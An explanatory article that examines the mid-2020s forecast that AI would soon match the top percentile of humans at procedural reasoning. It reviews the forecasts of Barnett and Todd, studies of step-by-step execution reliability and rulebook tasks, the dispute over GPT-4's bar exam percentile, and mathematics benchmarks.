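# Will AI soon solve any problem that top humans can solve? The forecast, its basis and the record of earlier predictions

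## The forecast and the argument for it

In the mid-2020s some researchers and forecasters predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon solve any hard problem that very able humans can solve by step-by-step reasoning. Examples include proving a theorem and finding the fault in a large computer program. Forecasters differed on the scope, the date and their degree of confidence, so the prediction's accuracy depends on which version one is judging. By December 2026 it had largely come true for problems whose answers a person or a machine can quickly check, but people still disagreed about how far that success extends to other work.

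The general forecast is that within a few years AI systems will be able to solve any hard problem that people in the top percentile can solve by procedural reasoning. Procedural reasoning means reaching an answer through a sequence of steps that someone could state and check, and it includes finding new procedures as well as carrying out known ones. The top percentile means the best 1% of a stated group, working under stated conditions. The choice of group matters a great deal, since the best 1% of research mathematicians can solve much harder mathematical problems than the best 1% of all adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) sets out a scale, proposed by Morris and colleagues, on which a "Virtuoso" system performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo count as Virtuosos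 on that scale, each at one narrow task.

The clearest narrow version comes from Matthew Barnett, who wrote *The promise of reasoning models* in February 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Barnett gave odds of roughly 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI would surpass top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. Given any mathematical statement, the AI would have 30 days to find a correct proof or disproof, and it would have to succeed more often on average than any individual mathematician could in the same time. This bar is much higher than the top percentile because it compares the AI with the best single person, but it applies only to mathematics.

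Benjamin Todd made a broader forecast in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and revised in October 2026 by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In the first version, he extrapolated that by 2028 AI models would reason better than humans, have expert knowledge in every domain and complete projects of several weeks on their own. Company leaders have gone further. Todd quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, as expecting AI to be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years if the trend continues.

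The forecast in its general form does not cover robots, employment or economic growth. Barnett thought it also excluded most economically valuable tasks, such as video editing. Instructions for the software are all over the internet, but the skill of judging whether each frame looks right is hardly written down anywhere, and feedback on a particular cut is slow and expensive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. The forecast concerns only the first of these. Electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, though software can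 spread faster. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict missing pieces of text. The training software measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the numbers to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of pieces of data. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model with broad knowledge but erratic behavior. Further training makes the model useful, for instance by steering it towards answers that human raters prefer.

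A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which they give it problems with checkable answers and adjust it towards the attempts that a checker accepts. OpenAI's o1, which first appeared in September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were early examples.

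A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to compare AI systems with each other and with people. One of the best known, GPQA Diamond, consists of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer and other people cannot, even after searching online for half an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on it in 2023. OpenAI's o1 scored 70 per cent in 2024, about the same as the doctorate holders. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems all score too high for it to distinguish between them.

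Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to do most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems out of 100. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. A stricter definition requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. An AI could fulfil the forecast about procedural reasoning without meeting any of these definitions, for example because it couldn't remember last week's work.

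A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. People can easily misread it as a prediction that the event will happen in that year. On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A forecaster whose median is 2033 thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive after that year.

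### Four premises

Forecasters seldom lay their argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction is the following:

1. Many hard cognitive tasks consist of procedural reasoning.
2. Developers can train AI systems for such tasks, because a checker can judge the answers.
3. Measured progress is fast and steady.
4. No barrier separates the present ability of AI systems from that of the top percentile of humans.

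If all four hold, AI should reach the top percentile at such tasks within a few years. If few hard tasks turned out to be procedural, the forecast could still be true but would matter less. If progress slowed, it would come true later than predicted. If training failed, or AI hit a barrier below the top percentile, the forecast would be false.

The premise that many hard tasks are procedural is easiest to accept for mathematics and programming. Barnett found it plausible that reasoning models would also greatly improve legal writing, theoretical science and financial modelling, where people can recognise good work even if nobody can prove it correct. He mentioned Paul Grice's 1975 paper on logic and conversation, which philosophers widely regard as a strong argument although it contains no formal proof. The premise would be weaker if experts in hard fields turned out to succeed mainly through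 things they cannot put into steps, such as a trained eye or a sense of which question is worth asking. There is some evidence for this. Todd points out that software engineers spend much of their time working out what to build and coordinating with other people. If writing code is half of the job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the former time, so output does not quite double.

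The case for trainability rests on how quickly attempts can be made and checked. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, can judge many attempted proofs without human help, and a model can produce the attempts in parallel. A robot arm loading a dishwasher may need several minutes for one attempt. Barnett added a second condition, that the pretraining text must already contain a lot of information relevant to the task. Evidence against the premise would be a class of checkable problems on which heavy training brought little gain, or on which models mastered the training problems but failed at new ones of the same kind. Weak results on tasks without a good checker would not refute the premise, but they would limit what follows from it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but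 cautioned that it may not extend to tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

There is a good deal of data on the pace of progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The evaluation group METR measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete. According to 80,000 Hours, that length doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. A lasting slowdown in these trends would count against the premise, as would rising scores without a matching gain in usefulness.

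There was reason to expect progress to slow. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* pointed out that if developers kept increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every few months, as between o1 and its successor o3, they would reach the limit of their total training compute, perhaps within a year. Growth in compute would then fall to about fourfold a year, and progress might also slow. By October 2026 reinforcement learning did take up most of the training compute, 80,000 Hours reported, yet results in mathematics were still arriving faster than Todd had expected. However, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reviewed the signs of acceleration one by one in August 2026 and found them less decisive than they first appear.

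The hardest premise to support directly is that there is no barrier, since one can be sure of this only after AI systems have passed the point in question. Barnett predicted a leap in mathematics based on the precedent of Go. DeepMind's Go programs improved very quickly once the company scaled up their computing power, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol sooner than most forecasters had expected. Todd argued that because people learn messy intellectual work in a few decades, a machine should in principle be able to learn it too. His argument supports the possibility of such a machine, but it is not evidence that present methods will produce one, or of when that might happen.

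If there were a barrier, systems would stay below expert level on new kinds of problem even as developers spent ever more on training. Sarma and colleagues would look for it in training runs that cost $10 billion or more, checking especially whether the gains extend to unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and reasoning over long periods. They also cite a 2024 experiment that pointed towards such a limit. AI agents outperformed human experts on short research-engineering tasks, but the humans made better use of additional hours.

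### Todd's argument of March 2025

Todd's article is a full example of this reasoning. He attributed recent progress to four drivers, argued that all four would continue until at least 2028, and asked where that would lead.

Todd's argument began with pretraining. The computing power used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of it go about three times further every year. Combined, these gave a twelvefold yearly rise in what Todd called effective compute. He estimated that it had increased 300,000-fold from GPT-2, which in 2019 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4, and he expected room for another increase of that size by around 2028. That date is consistent with his growth rate, since twelvefold yearly growth compounds to 300,000-fold in about five years and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Such a model would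 cost about $10 billion to train, which the largest technology companies could afford.

His second driver was reinforcement learning on checkable problems. He argued mainly that it had a lot of room to grow. DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on this stage of R1's training, so a company willing to spend $1 billion could scale it up a thousandfold. The method also generates its own training data. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them, which can then attempt harder problems. Todd expected some of the skill to carry over to areas such as business strategy, where success is harder to judge, and he called how much would carry over a crucial question.

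The third was longer thinking. Todd estimated that GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI built o1, could work usefully on a problem for about a minute before it made too many mistakes or drifted off topic. He estimated that o1 could produce about as much reasoning as a person could in an hour. OpenAI had shown that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it thought for up to 100 times longer than normal. A user can also run a model on the same problem many times and take the most frequent answer, paying for ability that would otherwise arrive only with a later model.

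The fourth driver was agents. An agent is a reasoning model with a memory and access to tools, which plans, acts, records the result and revises the plan until it reaches its goal or determines that it cannot. Small gains in reliability have large effects in such a loop. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of completing 20 steps in a row; at 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 82 per cent. In early 2025 the best models managed tasks that take a person just under an hour. Todd extended METR's trend to the end of 2028 and projected that models would then manage tasks that take a person several weeks.

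Todd did not expect the drivers of progress to continue indefinitely. After about 2028, another tenfold increase in scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and strain the supply of electricity and advanced chips, and the research workforce could not keep doubling either. By around 2030, either AI would be good enough to speed up its own development or progress would slow markedly. He thought the two outcomes about equally likely, but said his figure varied between 30 and 80 per cent from day to day. In the October 2026 revision, he gave a 40 per cent chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent to a slower arrival before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else.

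Most of that uncertainty concerned agents and long projects. Todd called agency the most uncertain of his drivers, but in March 2025 he already thought AI that reasons better than almost all humans when given an hour was "basically here". His case is therefore much stronger for the forecast about procedural reasoning than for AGI. The drivers give reasons to expect fast progress on tasks where a checker exists. For tasks without one, he relied on some of that progress carrying over and on researchers having found a new driver every year or two.

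Opponents deny that success on problems with checkable answers carries over to judgement, learning on the job and long real-world projects, so they don't accept that it amounts to solving any problem that top humans can solve. Some of them also deny that language models can reach human-level intelligence without a different design. Sarma and colleagues describe the computer scientist Yann LeCun as holding this view.

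## What procedural reasoning is

People who disagree about whether AI can reason often have different abilities in mind. Procedural reasoning includes execution, which means carrying out a given procedure without error, and discovery, which means finding a sequence of steps that solves a new problem. Some researchers use the term for execution alone. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) defines the term as carrying out multi-step computations that follow rules, so the illusion it describes has no bearing on whether a model can discover a proof. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates execution from planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order.

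Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle can involve discovering a method or executing a known one. A player starts with n disks stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple method is to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. This takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Someone who works out this method discovers it, while someone who learns it from a book and then writes out all 1,023 moves executes it. A person who has seen the three-disk puzzle many times may simply recall the seven moves.

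A mathematics olympiad problem mainly tests discovery. The contestant gets a statement to prove and no procedure for proving it. A marker can check every line of the finished proof, and many lines may be easy, but the contestant had to find them. Recall can look like discovery here too, if the contestant has seen a very similar problem before.

Processing a claim under a long manual is mostly execution. The clerk has to find the rules that apply, follow them in the right order and notice the exceptions. The clerk also needs some judgement, for example to decide whether an illness mentioned in a patient's history still counts as active. Choosing a research question, by contrast, is almost all judgement. No rule produces the answer, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

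### The doubt of 2024

In 2024 it was still unclear whether language models could do either kind of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. That June, a writer using the name eggsyntax explained this doubt in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. The essay defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking and the ability to apply it in new situations. If language models lacked this ability and scaling them up could not provide it, forecasts of AGI within a few years would be much less plausible.

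The best evidence for the doubt came from puzzles. Language models did badly at Blocksworld, a classic problem of rearranging coloured blocks, and failed almost completely when researchers disguised it with nonsense words. They also did badly on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that clever people find fairly easy. François Chollet, who created ARC, argued that the models only match new problems to patterns from an enormous store of examples, and that they would never do the work of an AI researcher however large they became. A third piece of evidence, a test of scheduling meetings and trips, was discredited when a reader found that it was full of errors. For example, one problem required a journey but didn't say how long it took.

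The disguised Blocksworld was also a questionable test. Its designers used phrases such as "pain object", and eggsyntax thought that people would barely have understood the most heavily disguised versions either.

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers whom eggsyntax cites, had a less pessimistic explanation. A model that fails at 5% of steps will complete a 15-step task only about 46% of the time (0.95^15). On this view, the models could reason but were unreliable, and further scaling would help.

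OpenAI's first reasoning model settled much of the argument. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (November 2024), eggsyntax reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, up from a previous best of 57.6%, and 52.8% of the disguised ones, up from 4.3%. eggsyntax raised their estimate from 65% to 80% that the current approach would lead to original AI research. In a later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax considered the question answered and saw no fundamental limit in the design of language models. They were by then 80% confident that language models would reach AGI, meaning the ability to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people, if progress continued as expected.

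The puzzle results do not support a conclusion that strong. A perfectly general reasoner would do equally well whatever the blocks were called, but o1-preview's score fell 45 percentage points when the names changed. In the discussion below the November essay, eggsyntax claimed more narrowly that the new results overturned the best evidence that language models could not reason about novel problems at all. That seems right, but it leaves open how reliably they could do so.

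### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that it never corrects them. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. It succeeds half the time when p^n = 0.5, which means n = ln 0.5 / ln p. This is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues give the general form, ln s / ln p, for any required success rate s.

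When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the 50% length ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress can therefore appear to be slowing on short tests while the length of task that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

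A model can complete longer procedures if it checks its work. Suppose it checks every step and redoes any step that fails until it passes, and that the check catches a share c of the errors and never rejects a correct step. The error rate among accepted steps is then (1 − p)(1 − c) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]. With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.1%, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 687. The extra work is small, since the model has to repeat only about one step in a hundred.

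| Success per step (p) | 50% length, no repairs | 80% length, no repairs | 50% length if checks catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 4 steps | 132 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 687 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 6,925 steps |

As c approaches 1, the length grows without limit. For formal proofs, a proof assistant brings c close to 1 because it rejects any step that does not follow. When a model checks its own work, c is usually well below 1, because a model that has misread a rule may misread it the same way again.

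Real error rates can also be higher than the formula predicts if one mistake makes the next more likely. The formula is based on the number of steps, whereas METR's time horizon measures how long a whole task takes a person. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) warns against equating the two, since the error rate on trivial steps is a different quantity. A task that takes a person a day may contain only a few steps that are hard to get right, or thousands.

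### Tests of execution

The best-known test of execution began as a test of reasoning in general. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps, for instance by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. The team took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at around eight disks, which takes at least 255 moves. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

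The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same problem size. Since they no longer had to find the method, at least part of their weakness had to be in carrying it out.

Length was not the only difficulty, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seen few of them in training. If so, some of the success on the Tower of Hanoi was recall.

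The paper drew several replies. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the tests ran into limits on output length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. The first objection is sound for large puzzles, because the models could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, which leaves less than two tokens per move. But the output limit can't easily explain failures on puzzles that take 255 moves, and the second objection doesn't apply to the 11-move river crossing, which had a solution.

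Sinha and colleagues offered a better explanation. The models had followed the correct method for many moves before they went wrong, so they evidently knew the plan. To test only how well models carry out a plan, the researchers designed a task that required no planning and no recall of facts from training. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

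Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models that went through the full test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Earlier mistakes were part of the reason. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models, including much larger ones, became more likely to get the next turn wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes probably goes on to contain more. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong.

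The team also measured how many additions the leading models could complete in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude's to one in 1,900. Both models would have scored above 99.9% on a test of single steps. Large models that answered without writing out their reasoning managed no more than six additions. Addition is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order and doesn't have to keep track of one exact state from start to finish.

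Samiei and colleagues removed that shortcut in November 2025. They used finite-state machines, imaginary devices that are always in one of a fixed set of states. The current state and the latest action determine the next state. The prompt listed every rule, for example that the action "red" leads from the state "cat" to the state "desk". The researchers recorded whether each of the model's moves was correct given its previous answer, and whether the model was still on the correct path from the start. On a machine with four states and five actions, the best Qwen model was still on the correct path only about half the time.

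They then compared two machines with 80 rules each. With 40 states and two actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still on the correct path after 50 steps in every run. With two states and 40 actions, it was still on the correct path in only about half the runs, which under the simple formula means an error rate of 1.4% per step. They think the model had trouble picking out the right rule from 40 similar ones. Accuracy collapsed when models were given two actions at once, but it recovered considerably when they wrote down the intermediate state. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a lighter model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the study included no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so its results are weak evidence about the best systems of the time.

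The same caution applies to *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, May 2026), a larger study that tested 15 open models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 arithmetic procedures. Each procedure gave two starting numbers and a list of instructions, such as adding the third result to the first. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. It fell by a further 24 points when a step could depend on results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one. Models that gave a wrong first answer hardly ever corrected it later in the same output.

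These averages combine very different cases. A constant error rate that left 63% of answers correct after 5 steps would leave less than 0.02% correct after 95. Accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where some results exceeded 10^190. Even when all values stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 33.6%. Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate results of the ten models that usually showed them. On average, these models got through 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step one. In longer procedures, a larger share of first errors came from using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step, though arithmetic slips remained the most common. Some failures had little to do with reasoning. At 95 steps, 43% of incorrect responses contained no readable answer.

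One of the 15 models was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and its accuracy fell by more than 55 points between 5 and 95 steps. It did much better when *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) had it compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The model had to make 196 calls to simple tools in the right order and carry four large numbers exactly from one call to the next. One wrong digit ruins the result, so a model that got each call right 99% of the time would succeed in about 14% of runs. Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 produced the correct one.

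That figure overstates how often the model succeeded, because it excludes another 71 runs, some of them abandoned during development, that ended without any fingerprint. Counting every run, the success rate was 20%. Still, a fairly small model can carry an exact state through nearly 200 dependent steps. Success depended most on whether the software kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it at each turn. When Pai and Xian removed that reasoning but kept the same model and instructions, the success rate collapsed.

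In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and did the arithmetic. It computed each operation three times and returned the majority answer, which removed most of its slips. But Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally in their task. Voting works best when errors are scattered, because if most attempts share a mistake, the majority answer is wrong.

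### Long rulebooks

In ordinary work the procedure is rarely a neat list. The worker has to find the relevant rules among thousands of others, and this step was already the weak point in the finite-state-machine study.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RuleWorld, a collection of 4.94 million invented rules. One rule is that anyone who enters a forest catches fire. The rules contradict common sense so that a model cannot answer from prior knowledge. With 1,000 rules in the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 73% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78%. Both did much worse on chains of two to four links, where one rule's conclusion was the starting point for the next. GPT-5.5 got 47% of these right and Claude 64% when the rules were in plain English, and both scored lower when the rules were in logical notation.

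Finding the rules was a large part of the problem. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and two other models only the rules each question needed, the models scored between 74% and 90%. GPT-5.1 had averaged 68% when given all 1,000 rules. The researchers also trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to look up the relevant rules afresh at each step. It scored 89% in the 1,000-rule test, well above GPT-5.5. It had been trained on rules of the same kind, but it still did fairly well on new ones, which suggests that training can reduce the difficulty.

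Soni, Murtaza and colleagues at the insurer Manulife used real manuals in *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) and got far worse results. In one task, GPT-5 read the summary of a hospital stay and had to list the correct diagnosis codes under a manual whose index alone has 1,304 pages. In the other, it read the facts of a US federal criminal case and had to calculate the offence level, a number that helps determine the sentence. The team tried four set-ups, from a single search of the manual to an agent that split the work among specialised helpers. GPT-5 got the set of codes exactly right in at most 1% of 1,000 hospital cases, and the offence level exactly right in at most 15.5% of 200 criminal cases.

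The scoring was strict. The average hospital case had about 13 codes, so a clerk who got each one right 95% of the time would get the whole list right in only about half of cases. Partial scores are fairer, but they were also poor. GPT-5, in its best set-up, found 37% of the correct codes, and 59% of the codes it gave were correct. In the criminal cases, GPT-5's average error was at least 2.3 levels, and a difference of three can add tens of months to a sentence.

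There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. The reference answers for the hospital cases were codes assigned by hospital staff, and coders disagree with each other, though Soni and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap. GPT-5 had instructions to leave out a code rather than guess, which must have lowered the share of codes it found. Above all, no human coders took the test under the same conditions, so the results can't show how GPT-5 compares with the average coder, let alone the top percentile.

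The team examined 50 failed runs by an agent that browsed the manual with search tools. In 38 of them, the first visible fault was a loss of overall consistency, often because the agent had chosen the wrong branch of the manual early on and then continued sensibly within it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes the same pattern in other kinds of work. A missing filter or a wrong assumption gets into an agent's notes and the agent later treats it as fact, so each step can look reasonable even though the result is wrong.

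### New proofs and old rulebooks

By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet systems of the same general kind have trouble with a coding manual that thousands of clerks use every day. This is in large part because repeated attempts help a system discover something much more than they help it follow a procedure when nothing checks its work.

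Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of finding a proof in one attempt. If its attempts are independent, 500 of them will contain at least one correct proof with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and a checker can pick it out. The failed attempts only use up computing time. In the clerk's task, the probability of success is p^n, since every step has to be right. Running the model 500 times would produce many different lists of codes, with no quick way to tell which one was correct. A model can therefore be very good at finding proofs but unreliable at the clerk's task, even with the same error rate per step.

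Larger models make fewer errors per step, but that may not be enough for long tasks. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithms, found that models needed to break a long task into parts to remain stable. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, success on long tasks depends on the whole system around the model, including how it stores information and recovers from mistakes. This fits well with the difference Pai and Xian made by keeping earlier reasoning in view.

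Ordinary software can handle some of the execution. A model that makes mistakes in the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle can write a program of a few lines that prints them all correctly. This makes the Apple result less important in practice than it first appeared. Writing a program helps less with a hospital summary, because someone has to read the notes and decide which rules they trigger before any program can apply them. Sinha and colleagues point out that even calling the right tools in the right order takes reliable execution.

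Most of the execution studies also did not test the best models of their time. Shojaee and colleagues mostly chose models whose reasoning they could read, and the o3-mini they tested was a smaller version of o3. Panda and colleagues tested no frontier commercial models. Soni and colleagues published results for GPT-5 alone in September 2026, a year after Sinha and colleagues had tested the same model, when GPT-5.5 had been out since April. Yu and colleagues did test GPT-5.5, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others, and GPT-5.5 still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong with 1,000 rules in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues compared several leading commercial models of their time, and the best completed five times as many steps as the next, so one model's result may be a poor guide to another's. GPT-5's 1% on hospital codes is therefore not a sound estimate for the systems that were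 proving new theorems in late 2026.

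## Measuring AI against the top percentile of humans

An AI system's rank can change greatly depending on which people it is compared with. The best-documented example is the dispute over GPT-4's rank on the bar exam, the test that law graduates in the United States must pass to practise.

### The bar exam dispute

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use. GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400, which would be enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

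Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compared the same result with other groups of people. The 90th percentile came from an approximate conversion based on candidates who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are trying again after failing in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez's estimates for other groups were well below the original figure:

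| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July candidates | about 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. It ranked near the top of a group in which many people had already failed once, and slightly below the middle of the group that had qualified to practise law. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who made the original estimate rejected Martínez's conclusion. Whoever is right about the February candidates, a claim about how GPT-4 compares with lawyers needs lawyers as the comparison group, and GPT-4 did worst in that row. Compared with people who passed, it was about average on the whole exam but in the bottom sixth on the essays, the part most like a lawyer's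 written work.

### Group, time, tools and success rate

"Top percentile" has no definite meaning without a specified group, time limit, set of tools and success rate. The bar exam shows how much the choice of group matters. Time can matter as much, since a mathematician who can't solve a problem in an afternoon may solve it in a year.

A newer complication is whether the humans in the comparison may use AI. A mathematician with an AI assistant can solve more problems than the same mathematician with only a library. If the humans may use AI, their results improve whenever the systems do, and an AI working alone may never get clearly ahead of them.

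The success rate matters because an AI system can make repeated attempts, and a checker can then pick out a correct one. A system that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will solve it about 64% of the time if it makes 20 independent attempts. Whether it beats an expert who would solve the problem half the time depends on whether those 20 attempts count as one try.

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-month AGI, for example, outperforms experts who have a month for each task. The AI itself has no time limit.

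One objection to this definition is that an expert's quick answer can rest on years of learning. A physicist may answer a question about string theory in a second by using intuitions built up over decades, while an AI without those intuitions might never find the answer. Ngo thought it unfair to test an AI on the particular questions that one expert has studied. He said that spending a month designing a new kind of laser sensor would require a one-month AGI.

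The objection also applies to tasks of equal length. A person might take a month to summarise a 10,000-page book or to work out the design principles of a new sensor, but only the second task requires building up a set of concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo accepted that AI would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, but he expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think.

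Ngo's definition requires a system to outperform just over half of the expert group. For the forecast, one can raise that share to 99%. A system reaches the top percentile on a set of problems if it solves more of them than 99% of the people in the named group would, each working for time t with the named tools.

Few tests specify all of this, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* comes close. This benchmark of unsolved problems began in early 2026 with 14 problems. Each mathematician who contributed a problem estimated how long the person best able to solve it would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. The estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The comparison group for each problem is thus a single person, much as in Barnett's forecast. The contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

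### Some, most or all

The forecast that AI will solve any problem that top humans can solve is easy to confuse with two weaker claims, that it will solve some of those problems or most of them. A single solved problem establishes the "some" claim, but the "most" claim requires a set of problems chosen without regard to the AI's results, and a count of the failures as well as the successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls this the "denominator". In July 2026 Epoch AI considered the best AI results in mathematics impressive, but found it hard to tell how common such results were among problems of real interest.

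Testing a sample of problems cannot prove that an AI system can solve every problem top humans can solve. A single failure disproves the claim, while a run of successes only limits how often the system is likely to fail. If it solves all n problems in a fair sample, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. This limit is about 1% after 300 successes in a row, and 39% after six, the number of problems in a mathematical olympiad.

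The strongest claim is that AI can solve every problem that people in the top percentile can solve in a given time. When an AI solves a problem that has defeated everyone for decades, it shows that AI can solve some problems that these people can't, at least in the time they have already spent on them, but not that it can solve every problem they can. A system could prove a famous conjecture and still fail at something that a good doctoral student would finish in a month.

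An AI's failure to solve an open problem is not evidence against the claim that it can solve most problems that top humans can solve, because top humans have not solved that problem either. The best evidence on the claim comes from problems that people have solved but whose solutions the AI has not seen. Open problems show how far the AI can go beyond human results.

### Problems that people have already solved

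The International Mathematical Olympiad sets most of its test conditions in advance. Each country sends up to six school pupils, who attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours a day and no computers. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored high enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, later told Epoch AI that basically every leading model had reached gold on the latest olympiad.

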